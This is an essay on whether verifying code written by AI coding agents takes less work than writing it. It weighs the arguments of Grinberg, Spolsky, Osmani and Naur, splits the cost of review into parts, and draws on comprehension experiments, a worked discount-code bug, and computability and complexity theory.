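# Is verifying AI-written code easier than writing it? The comprehension argument in code review

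## The two claims in dispute

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. The author usually submits the change for approval as a pull request, a proposed set of edits to the codebase (the program's source files), before anyone merges it. Suppose a developer wants an online shop to accept discount codes. The developer edits a few files in a separate copy of the codebase and opens a pull request. A colleague, the reviewer, first sees the diff, the lines the change adds and removes. The reviewer reads it, opens other files when the diff is not enough, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change, asks for another version or rejects it.

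The reviewer judges the code against its specification, meaning what the code is supposed to do, whether that is written down or only in someone's head. A written request for the discount feature might specify ten percent off but not whether a customer can combine two discount codes. A reviewer who doesn't know whether that is allowed cannot tell if the diff is correct, even if every line is clear.

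Approving a code change involves several judgements. The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, which Google's Abseil project publishes online, describes three permissions that a change needs at the company. Another engineer must say that it "looks good to me", which means that the code makes sense and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase must accept it, and someone recognised as proficient in the programming language must find it readable. One person can hold more than one of these permissions, so a tech lead may need only a colleague's agreement, while an intern also needs an owner's. Approval means that somebody besides the author has some confidence in the change, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is free of faults. Verification is the broader term for gaining justified confidence that code meets its specification, by reading, testing,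 proof or a mix of them.

The meaning of "code review" has changed. The University of Michigan's lecture slides *Code Review* (2023) contrast today's tool-supported practice with formal inspection, in which a team meets and goes through existing code by a fixed process. According to lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, "code review" once meant either such an inspection or one person's review of an entire component, and researchers were most interested in inspection in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who uses the older studies therefore has to check what the participants were reading, since reviewing a whole component is a different task from reviewing a forty-line diff in a familiar file.

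Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. They wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests on the hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). This figure counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and it is a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects, as Rojas notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). The share is higher inside AI companies. Google put it at 75 percent of new code in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives 90 percent for the code behind Anthropic's model Claude.

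### Grinberg, Spolsky and Osmani

An agent's pull request needs the same approval as any other, so somebody has to review it. The dispute is over whether reviewing the code is less work for that person than writing it. In his 2025 essay *Why Generative AI Coding Tools and Agents Do Not Work For Me*, the software developer Miguel Grinberg says that for him it is not. He is responsible for whatever goes into his projects, so he will not add code that he has not reviewed thoroughly. Reviewing someone else's code takes him at least as long as writing it himself would, so he saves no time when an agent writes it quickly.

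Grinberg supports this with a saying most programmers know, which he traces to Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000): "It's harder to read code than to write it." Spolsky called this a fundamental law of programming and used it to explain why Netscape, the browser company, had made the mistake of throwing away its code and starting again. Netscape had gone almost three years without a major release. Spolsky argued that programmers find old code hard to read, conclude that it is a mess, and want to replace it, but that they are probably wrong about the mess. He describes a two-page function that only has to display a window but has gained odd extra lines over the years. Those lines fix bugs that occurred when a computer lacked Internet Explorer, ran low on memory, or had its floppy disk pulled out halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to find.

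The essay as a whole supports Grinberg less than the one sentence does. Spolsky measured nothing. He was comparing reading old, well-used code with replacing it, which is different from reviewing a fresh change, and he advised keeping the code. He argued that writing feels easier partly because the writer has not yet run into the problems that the old code already solves, so the feeling is a poor guide to how much work is involved. A programmer who throws out an agent's change because reading it is a chore could be making a small version of Netscape's mistake, though the parallel is loose because the agent's new code has not had years of use.

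Still, the saying has lasted because programmers recognise the experience. In 2003 Diomidis Spinellis, in *Reading, Writing, and Code*, treated it as a known fact that lacked a theory, and compared it with finding the way to an unfamiliar shopping mall. In 2022 the developer Jake Worth defended it with a few lines from a site where programmers post things they have learned and visitors can "like" a post. When a visitor clicks the icon, the code checks whether the number of likes equals a stored maximum and, if so, raises the maximum by one. It then adds one to the likes and moves on to sending a notification. Any programmer can follow those lines in seconds, but it is harder to see why the site stores a maximum at all. Perhaps visitors can withdraw a like, and the maximum keeps the site from announcing the same milestone twice. The person who wrote the line knew the reason, but a reader has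 to guess it or look for it.

Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) starts from a seemingly opposite observation. Osmani, also a software engineer, attributes the past success of code review to a "happy accident of relative speed". Senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning it, and the team learned how its system fitted together by reading one another's diffs. An agent can now produce a thousand lines, often solid ones, in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, so the slow step is now for a person to become confident that the change is right.

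Grinberg's and Osmani's claims can both be true. Suppose a senior engineer could write a change in one hour, a junior would need five, and the senior needs an hour and a half to review it properly (the numbers are invented). Grinberg's claim holds because the senior would have finished sooner by writing the change. Osmani's also holds because the review took less than a third of the junior's time. Review was faster than writing in Osmani's old team because the two people differed in skill, so the team's experience doesn't show whether either person could review code faster than they could write it.

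Osmani goes further in one place, describing writing as the slow, demanding part of the job and reading as quick and easy. Applied to a single person, that contradicts Grinberg. Neither offers measurements. Grinberg reports his own experience, and Osmani recalls how teams used to work. By the end of his essay, Osmani partly agrees with Grinberg, concluding that agents have made code easy to write but left it as hard to understand as before.

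### Three comparisons

Much of the quarrel comes from sliding between three comparisons that share a vocabulary.

Grinberg compares one person reviewing a change with the same person writing it. This is the comparison that bears on the comprehension argument, which claims that verifying code requires the understanding its author needed and so cannot take much less effort than writing it. Because understanding differs from person to person, measuring the effort it takes requires holding the person's skill, knowledge of the codebase and grasp of the specification fixed, and varying only the task. If the writer and the reviewer are different people, as in Osmani's old team, the result mixes the effort the task requires with the differences between the people. "Writing" also has to cover everything an author does before submitting: working out what the request means, choosing an approach, typing,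 running the code and repairing it. Typing is often the smallest part, and comparing reading speed with typing speed would miss most of the work in both reviewing and writing.

Writing and reviewing are hard to compare directly because whichever a person does first teaches them most of what they need to do the other on the same change. An experimenter has to have one group write a change and a similar group review it, or have the same people write one change and review a similar one. Either way, the comparison depends on how well the groups or changes are matched.

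Osmani's thousand lines illustrate a different comparison, between how fast a person reads code and how fast a machine generates it. That gap is enormous and growing, which explains why unread code piles up, but it can't show whether reviewing code is easier than writing it. If next year's agents generated code ten times as fast, the gap would be ten times as wide. But for a developer choosing between reviewing a change and writing it by hand, each option would involve almost the same work as before, apart from a shorter wait for the generated code.

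Managers mostly care about a team's review capacity against its output, but these figures can also mislead about whether reviewing a change is easier than writing it. Suppose a team has fifty hours a week for code, and each change takes four hours to write and one to review, so the team completes ten a week. It then brings in agents that draft sixty changes a week. Reviewing them all would take sixty hours, so the queue grows every week even if the team stops writing code itself. Yet reviewing a change still takes a quarter of the time that writing it would. A team that gives an agent only two small changes a week won't have a queue, even if each review takes longer than writing the change would have.

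*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms and finds a review bottleneck after the arrival of agents. This finding matters a great deal for how much software those firms ship, but it fits Grinberg's claim and its denial equally well. Agents' changes may also differ in kind from other changes. According to GitHub figures reported by Rojas, about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others. A reviewer may spend longer on an agent's pull request simply because it contains more, and the same person would presumably have needed longer to write it.

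### What "easier" can mean

Even for the same person, reviewing can be easier than writing in one sense and harder in another. Grinberg's claim is about time. Spolsky's is closer to effort: he says programmers write their own function for splitting up text because that is "easier and more fun" than figuring out how the old one works. Effort and time don't always match. On the blog Made of Bugs (2010), the programmer Nelson Elhage, who believed in code review, admitted that a day of nothing else felt unsatisfying and unproductive, partly because review seemed optional in a way that other work did not. An hour of disagreeable work can seem longer than an hour of absorbing work, which is a reason to be cautious about any programmer's estimate of how long reviewing takes, including Grinberg's, if no one has timed it.

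"Easier" can also mean that people get the task right more often. For a reviewer, the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of the faults present that the reviewer finds. A reviewer might check a change in a tenth of the time it would take to write, but find only half of its faults. Whether the time saved justifies missing the other half depends on how much harm those faults cause, and on how many faults would remain if the same person had written the code by hand.

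The time a review takes has to be judged together with the mistakes it misses. A reviewer can approve a change with one click at any point, whereas an author has to keep working until some code runs. The developer's post *How much code should you review?* recalls workplaces where reviewers nitpicked style and others where a 2,000-line change got a "looks good to me", and its writer admits to both extremes when reading AI-generated code. Without a standard for how thorough a review must be, "reviewing is faster than writing" is trivially true, because a careless enough review takes almost no time.

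Grinberg and Osmani set different standards for review. Grinberg wants to understand all the code he accepts well enough to modify it later. Osmani agrees that whoever merges a change is answerable for it, but thinks agents now write too much code for humans to read every line. He would match the depth of a review to how much harm a mistake could do. A change to a configuration file would get an automatic style check and a quick look, while code that handles payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human reviewer who owns that system. Much of the apparent disagreement over how hard code is to read may be about how much of it people need to read.

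A reviewer can also save time by accepting a change only if it is obviously correct and discarding it otherwise. This makes each review short, but the total must include time spent on discarded attempts. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer accepts one attempt in four, each accepted change takes an average of twenty minutes of review, plus the time spent instructing the agent. The method also works only when a reviewer can quickly see that a change is correct, so it suits routine code better than code whose correctness depends on code in other files.

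The comprehension argument requires reviewers to be as confident in the code as they would have been in their own version, including in their ability to repair it later. A review that falls short of this standard may be sensible for a configuration file, but its speed is not evidence against Grinberg, who was talking about reviews that meet the standard.

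## The comprehension argument, premise by premise

Grinberg's complaint that reviewing takes him as long as writing describes one programmer's experience. The comprehension argument is an attempt to explain why other programmers should expect the same. People seldom set it out in steps, but it has roughly four premises:

1. To verify a change, a reviewer has to compare the code with its specification.
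2. The reviewer therefore has to understand the specification, as the author did.
3. The reviewer also needs a mental model of the code, a working understanding of what it does and why its author built it that way.
4. The author gets this model by writing the code, while the reviewer has to reconstruct it from the text.

The conclusion is that verifying code cannot take much less work than writing it.

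A user called mary, posting on a social network for Linux kernel developers, goes further and argues that review is harder than writing, and that it requires enough knowledge of the subject that the reviewer could often have written the code. According to mary, people who generate code because they don't know how to write it "by definition" cannot review it without as much effort as writing it would have taken.

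John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), makes a related point about outsourcing. Suppose he is building an app and a contractor sends him a big chunk of C code. He wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Verification tools are meant to check both, but he would first have to state what he wants in a formal language, which he expects to be at least as much work as writing the code. Often he doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it at all. Wentworth's difficulty starts with specifying what he wants, whereas mary's reviewer lacks the skill to write the code.

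The four premises list what a reviewer must understand but not how long that takes, so someone could accept them all and still think that a reviewer can reconstruct in ten minutes a model that took the author an afternoon to build. To reach the conclusion, the argument also needs the claim that reconstructing the model and checking the code against the specification takes about as much work as designing, writing and debugging the code. Peter Naur and Diomidis Spinellis each give a reason to believe this.

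### Naur's compiler and Spinellis's tree

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He calls this knowledge a theory, a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes.

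His main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Yet several of group B's major proposals for the extensions made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Instead, group B wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of additions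 had made it useless.

Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advises a team that inherits a program after its authors have gone to discard the text and solve the problem again, which he thinks would take no more effort and possibly less. Spolsky, who also thought code hard to read, gave Netscape the opposite advice. This part of Naur's essay bears most directly on review because it compares the effort the same people would need to understand existing code with the effort they would need to write new code. But he gives no measurements, and he is discussing whole programs whose authors have left, whereas a reviewer usually reads one change to a program they already partly know.

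In the compiler story, group A also reviewed group B's proposals, and could judge them instantly because it already had the theory of the compiler. Group B, which lacked the theory, had trouble with the design work. So the story is good evidence that a mental model matters, but not that reviewing is slow for someone who has one. Naur also remarks that programmers can usually make a given modification in many correct ways, only some of which fit the program's theory. A reviewer who cares only about correct behaviour may therefore need less than the full theory, while Grinberg, who expects to modify the code later, needs more of it.

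Other writers doubt that the text conveys as little of the theory as Naur thinks. The essay *Holding A Theory* points out that group B had the same documents as group A but didn't know which parts of them mattered. On this reading, documentation that directed newcomers to the right places could have passed on much of the theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view, arguing that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory of a program has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. That may be a good reason to write code that explains itself, but it doesn't show that the code now submitted for review does.

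Spinellis attributes the difficulty to reading itself. A programmer can start from a specification in many ways, but each decision rules out others, until the last character is often the only one that would make the program correct. He compares writing code to driving home from an unfamiliar shopping mall, with each turn leading back towards roads the driver knows, and reading code to driving there. Each way of interpreting a statement opens up new interpretations of the rest of the code, and only one path through them is right. If ten statements had two possible readings each, and nothing ruled any of them out, the reader would face 1,024 combinations.

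In real code, names, comments and tests rule out many possibilities, and a later line often makes clear what an earlier one meant. The analogy also fits the end of writing better than the beginning, when the file is empty and most of the available designs are bad.

Spinellis's examples suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on the code. He compares two versions of quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. A textbook version takes 19 lines of C, while one he found in a real library takes more than 130 because its programmers engineered it for efficiency. Their specifications are nearly the same, but the library version leaves a reader much more to reconstruct. But he also taught himself to program the original IBM PC's processor by reading 6,000 lines of the machine's low-level code, which IBM's programmers had organised clearly and commented on almost every line.

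### Splitting the cost

Naur and Spinellis give reasons to think that reconstructing a mental model of code is hard, but the question is whether it is harder than the work it replaces. For one person and one change, the time to write the code is the time needed to understand the specification (S), design a solution (D), and write and debug the code (K). The time for the same person to review the change is the time needed to understand the specification (S), reconstruct a mental model of the code (M), and compare the code with the specification (C).

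Writing = S + D + K

Reviewing = S + M + C

S appears on both sides and cancels, so reviewing is cheaper exactly when M + C is less than D + K. Here are two changes with invented times in minutes:

| Task | S | Remaining work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing either change | 30 | D 20 + K 40 | 90 |
| Reviewing a routine change | 30 | M 5 + C 10 | 45 |
| Reviewing a concurrency change | 30 | M 60 + C 40 | 130 |

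The routine change might add a field to a form the same way the last ten were added. The concurrency change affects code in which several things happen at once and share data. Suppose two customers' orders each perform two steps on a shared counter. The computer can interleave those four steps in six ways, or in 184,756 ways if each order has ten steps. An author can avoid thinking about nearly all of them by choosing a simple design, such as a lock that makes one order wait until the other has finished. A reviewer has to check whatever design the author chose, which is how M can exceed D.

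The table's assumption that both changes take 90 minutes to write favors the comprehension argument. A concurrency change that needs 100 minutes of reconstruction and comparison would probably also take longer than usual to debug. If K were 90 minutes, writing would take 140 minutes and reviewing would again be slightly faster.

Because of the shared specification, a review can't take less time than S. In the table this minimum is 30 minutes, a third of the writing time, but it can be a much larger share. A one-line correction to a tax calculation might take 80 minutes to find out the rule and ten to program, so even an instant check of the code would save only ten minutes. If the specification took five minutes to understand and the programming took 85, the minimum would be about 6 percent of the writing time. The second premise therefore limits how much time a reviewer can save, by an amount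 that varies from change to change, but it doesn't prove that the two tasks take the same time.

This also explains why mary's claim is nearly right when learning makes up most of the work. Suppose the developer needs three hours to learn an unfamiliar programming library before either writing or reviewing the routine change. Including that time, the change takes 270 minutes to write and 225 to review, so reviewing takes five-sixths as long as writing instead of half as long.

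However, reviewing may require less learning than writing, because recognising something is often easier than producing it. In a Hacker News discussion of Grinberg's essay, the commenter kenjackson claims to read x86, the low-level language of most PC processors, quite well, but to need considerable time to write even a basic program in it. Another commenter, globnomulous, denies that anyone can read and understand code faster than they can write and understand it "to the same degree of depth". In reply, kenjackson describes checking what the code does and whether it looks correct, without going over every design decision, and would agree with globnomulous if a review had to cover those too. They disagree more about how much a reviewer has to understand than about how fast people read.

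### Twenty-five minutes and four minutes

One recent experiment allows a rough comparison of D + K with M + C. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each participant wrote one solution unaided, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers then planted faults in the participant's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus. Participants had to find the faults only by reading the code.

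Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80 percent in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9 percent in code they had never seen. They needed about two minutes for their own code, compared with four for the unseen code. This supports the fourth premise, that writing code leaves the author with a mental model that a reader has to build. Part of the advantage was plain memory, because participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the faults they found in their own code. Five participants thought their mistakes while programming had taught them where to look. If so, some of the time an author spends debugging also makes the code easier to check.

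The conclusion of the comprehension argument is much less well supported. Participants took nearly 25 minutes on average to write a solution unaided, and just over four to check one they hadn't seen. They had read the task descriptions beforehand, so these times leave out most of S, and M + C is about a sixth of D + K.

Writing and checking were not held to the same standard, though. A written solution had to pass the experimenters' tests, while participants missed a third of the planted faults in the four-minute check, and about one in eight of the places they marked as faulty was fine. They also knew that there were faults to find, which a reviewer normally doesn't. Still, a check four times as long would have taken less time than writing, though it is unknown whether the extra minutes would have turned up the missing faults.

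The fourth premise also assumes that the author wrote the code themselves. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) describes programmers who used Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, to extend an existing codebase. With Copilot, they performed better on the task but understood the codebase no better. One participant passed all 13 tests by pasting in the assistant's first solution, then scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension. An author who works this way may understand the code no better than the reviewer does.

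### Two changed lines

Each of the Java tasks required only one method, a single named block of code. In ordinary review, much of M comes from code that the diff doesn't show. Suppose the online shop already accepts discount codes, and its owner now wants customers to be able to use each code on only a limited number of orders. A programmer edits an existing function, adding the check on `uses_left` in the third line and the whole of the fifth:

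```python
def order_total(items, code):
    total = sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)
    if code.uses_left > 0 and total >= code.minimum:
        total = total * (100 - code.percent) / 100
        code.uses_left = code.uses_left - 1
    return total
```

The function adds up the prices. If the discount code has uses left and the order reaches the minimum, the function takes off the percentage and lowers the number of remaining uses by one. A reviewer can match each step to the owner's request in a minute or two, and a test that runs the function once will pass.

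The fault lies in when the function runs. The shop calls `order_total` to show the total on the basket page as well as to charge the customer, so each view of the basket counts as one use of the discount code. If a customer typically opens the basket five times before paying, each order uses the code six times, and a code meant for 100 orders runs out after 16. The diff doesn't show this because the basket page already called the function before the change.

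To find the fault, the reviewer has to know what else runs this function. The programmer who built the basket page may already know. A newcomer has to search the codebase, open each file that uses the function and work out when that code runs, which might take five minutes in a small codebase and much longer in an old, tangled one. This search is M. Comparing "once per order" with "once per calculation" is C, and it then takes seconds. *ICPC25 Keynote* (2025), the slides for a talk at a conference on program comprehension, gives times for single questions of this kind, chosen because they were hard to answer. Finding out how some code was changing a data structure took 83 minutes, and finding where code assumed that certain tables already existed took 53.

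An author could easily make this mistake by not checking where the shop uses the function. But an author who tried the change in a running copy of the shop would have a good chance of seeing the number drop when the basket page reloaded. Debugging gives the author knowledge that someone who only reads the code has to search for. Reviewers can run the change too, but they often don't. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews, and the reviewer actively tested the change in four of them.

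Once somebody has pointed out the fault, it is easy to confirm by opening the basket twice and looking at the counter. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, uses this kind of case to illustrate the principle that evaluating is easier than generating, since a person can judge a reported bug much more easily than find it. That is true, but the person is only evaluating a report about one bug. A reviewer who approves `order_total` has to be confident that it contains no serious bugs, including any that nobody has reported.

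### When the reviewer already has the model

For the programmer who built the basket page, M was close to zero. On Hacker News, sesm makes the general point that reviewing is easy for somebody who already has a mental model of what the code should do and how, because they only have to check that the code conforms to it. With an arbitrary change from a colleague, the reviewer has to come up with the model first, which sesm considers the hardest part.

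The reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed support this. The researchers describe a reviewer's mental model as having three layers: the goals of the change, what the code does, and the links between the two. These correspond fairly closely to S, M and C. Reviewers often formed an expectation of the code from the change's title, its description or an earlier conversation, and then only had to confirm it. One was ready to approve a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". Five of the ten reviewers stressed the value of agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand. A technical lead who checks every change to one project went through a review without pausing, but said that a completely new kind of change could take an hour.

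Forming the expectation can itself take time. A reviewer who works out a design before opening the diff has spent D, so the whole review takes S + D + C. For the routine change in the table, that is 60 minutes, compared with 45 if the reviewer starts by reading the code. For the concurrency change, it is 90 minutes, which is 40 fewer than reconstructing somebody else's design would take but as long as writing the change. The 90-minute figure also assumes that the author chose the same design. If not, the reviewer has to reject the change or reconstruct the unfamiliar design. The reviewer saves the most time when they already have the model, for instance after approving ten similar changes last month.

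Expectations can also hide faults. In *comments can end up being very good at hiding bugs*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, viro (2024) explains why programmers review one another's code better than their own. When you know what a piece of code is supposed to do, you can look through it repeatedly without actually reading it, filling in what ought to be there. A reviewer who expects `order_total` to lower the count once per order may think it does, even when it doesn't.

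The Java experiment is compatible with this, even though people found the most faults in their own code, because the experimenters planted those faults after the solutions had passed the tests. The participants' models of their code were sound, so they could see where the altered code differed from them. When an author misunderstands something, the mistake is in the model as well as in the code, and rereading the code with the same model in mind is unlikely to expose it. A reviewer who builds a model independently does more work but has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

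### How much of a model is enough

The third premise requires the reviewer to have a mental model without specifying how complete it must be. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that experienced reviewers sometimes settled for a very incomplete one. Some looked only at the parts of a change that matched their expertise. One said that if a change was really big, he relied on the automated tests passing. These observations don't show whether the reviewers' confidence was justified, but they raise the possibility that a good review needs less than full understanding.

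The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* (July 2026) that nobody understands the whole of a large system, so a competent engineer has to make educated guesses and deal with the consequences. He thinks Naur is "dead wrong" about reviving programs, because at companies with thousands of engineers, often nobody who knew a codebase is left, and new people take it over anyway. Goedecke has done this himself, starting with one path through the program from end to end and branching out with careful changes. He considers rewriting from scratch, as Naur recommended, hopeless because a large system with users has thousands of odd cases that no team could reproduce. He allows that Naur probably had smaller programs in mind. The compiler GCC grew from about a hundred thousand lines in 1987 to more than fourteen million in 2015.

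Other programmers report similar experiences. *theory building without a mentor*, for example, is by a programmer whose day job is building theories of programs from only their code and documentation. Goedecke still accepts part of Naur's view, agreeing in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that an engineer's main product is knowledge of how the program works.

Jani Hartikainen, who writes the blog Codeutopia, answered Goedecke a month later. Hartikainen (2026) argues in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* that a newcomer can form a mental model of an unfamiliar codebase but can't recover the original theory from the code, because the code never contained the thinking behind it. He also objects to Goedecke's idea that teams can trade understanding for speed or legal compliance. In his view, a program's theory includes its legal requirements, known shortcuts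 and informal decisions between colleagues, so a programmer who takes these into account is still building the theory. Goedecke replied that keeping the theory simple is valuable in itself, and that a team gives up some of that simplicity whenever it adds complexity to please a customer.

The two agree on the more important point for code review, which is that a reviewer can work without recovering the author's original thoughts. The reviewer needs a model good enough to judge whether the change meets its specification and, by Grinberg's standard, to repair it later. Hartikainen accepts that people can build a working model from code. The original theory matters most when the specification leaves something out. If the shop's owner never mentioned whether cancelling an order should restore that use of the code, reading `order_total` won't answer the question, but the person who discussed the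 feature with the owner may know.

Goedecke's argument also doesn't show by itself that reviewing is less work than writing. If nobody understands a system of ten million lines, the person changing it doesn't either, and working from a partial model saves that person time on design just as it saves a reviewer time on reconstruction. The argument does rebut the idea that someone must absorb a whole codebase before approving forty lines. But it can be hard to know which part of the codebase to understand. To catch the fault in `order_total`, a reviewer needs only one fact about the rest of the shop's code, that the basket page runs the function, but the two changed lines give no reason to look for it.

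## What computability and complexity theory say

Many people doubt the comprehension argument because they know tasks where checking is far less work than doing. Solving a sudoku might take half an hour, but checking a finished one only requires making sure that each of the 27 rows, columns and small boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 could divide by each prime in turn and would succeed at the 23rd, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. In the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John D. Cook describes the same problem with two primes of 1,000 digits each. Checking them takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

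Computer scientists study this difference by asking how the work grows as the problem gets larger. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP because a correctly filled grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, for which checking a certificate is easier than solving the problem without one, but nobody has proved this.

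In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the everyday version of this idea "asymmetry of verification". Besides sudoku, he gives the example of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though any layperson can quickly verify that the site works.

However, the layperson checks much less than the engineers built. They can post a photo and see it appear, but they can't see whether a stranger could open their private photos, or what happens when a million people post at once. The faulty `order_total` would pass this check, because the basket page shows the right price every time, even though it also uses up the discount code.

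In the same essay, Wei says that for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing it. He adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Leetcode, a site of programming exercises, runs each submission against test cases written beforehand. Preparing tests saves more work when thousands of people attempt the same exercise than when a team makes a change only once. Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody chose. *LLM verification* (2025) lists "passes a specific test" among the properties of code that take little effort to verify, and "fulfills a specification" among those that take a lot.

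### One sorted list and a sorting program

Checking that one list has been sorted correctly takes less work than sorting it. Suppose a program has sorted a million numbers into ascending order. Checking the order takes 999,999 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, plus a check that the program hasn't lost or added any numbers. Sorting the list takes about 20 million comparisons with a good general method.

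A reviewer, though, has to be confident that the sorting program will sort every list correctly. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

The belief about P and NP doesn't carry over directly to code review. "This program has a fault" resembles a problem in NP, because an input on which the program goes wrong is a certificate that anyone can check by running it. "This program is right on every input" is the opposite claim, and no single successful run can establish it. Problems whose "no" answers have easily checked certificates belong to a class called co-NP. Cook notes a similar difficulty in showing that a problem has no solution: "how do you know whether you've looked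 hard enough?" Sometimes the proof is short, as with a sudoku that starts with two sevens in the same row.

Short answers exist for programs too. The figure of 2^128 tells us how long it would take to test every input, but a reader doesn't have to work that way:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

A function that returns the larger of two 64-bit integers, `a` and `b`, has 2^128 possible input pairs, but a programmer can verify it in seconds by checking two cases. If `a` is greater than `b`, the function returns `a`. Otherwise it returns `b`, which is at least as large. So a large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a function hard to verify. The difficulty depends on whether a short argument covers all the inputs and whether the reviewer can find it.

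### Rice's theorem

No general method can settle such questions for every program. The best-known proof concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* supposes that somebody has written `would_it_stop`, a function that correctly answers this question for any program and input. A programmer could then write a second program that takes a program as its input and uses `would_it_stop` to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, the second program runs forever, and if it is no, the second program stops. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what `would_it_stop` predicts, so nobody can write `would_it_stop`.

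In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what it computes, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rice's theorem covers "sorts every list correctly" but not "contains no loop", which concerns the program's text and can be checked with a simple search. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, summarises Rice's result and disputes a sweeping conclusion that others had drawn from it.

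Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't stop a person from verifying `larger`, or any other program whose author wrote it to be clear. *Design, Implement and Verify* points out that the theorem would otherwise seem to rule out writing any useful software. Programmers avoid this difficulty because they develop a program together with an understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it does what they want.

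A commenter on that essay adds that the theorem no longer applies if we consider only programs that fit in the universe. That is correct, because a program with limited memory has a finite number of possible states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

The essay's explanation applies more directly to authors than to reviewers, who get only as much of the author's understanding as they can from the code and any notes with it. If the code is clear, that may be nearly all they need.

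### Sending unclear programs back

Wentworth, who doubted that he could check a contractor's C code, wrote *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* in response to people who take their intuition from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the belief that P ≠ NP shows at most that verification is easier than generation for problems where verification is easy. He used the halting problem as a counterexample. Anyone can generate a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no procedure can verify for every program whether it halts.

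One commenter replied that this compares the easiest programs to write with the hardest ones to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments to verify it, but you could also just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a buyer who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. Such a contradiction is very hard to rule out, but the buyer can reject the program and ask for another.

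This is a sensible policy for code review, and it avoids Rice's theorem because the reviewer never has to judge every possible program. But the time spent on rejected attempts still counts, as it did for the reviewer who accepted one attempt in four, and the policy protects the reviewer only from code that looks unclear. Another comment under the post suggested that an adversary might deliberately look for code that will fool the buyer. Code can also fool a reviewer without anyone intending it, since `order_total` looks clear despite its fault.

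The discussion continued under Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, about his disagreement with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One commenter distinguished code that leaves a reviewer unsure from code the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The first kind isn't very risky, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. The commenter expected the second kind to be rare with a good reviewer, but admitted that reviewers still miss bugs. How rare it is depends on how people read code, so a theorem can't settle it.

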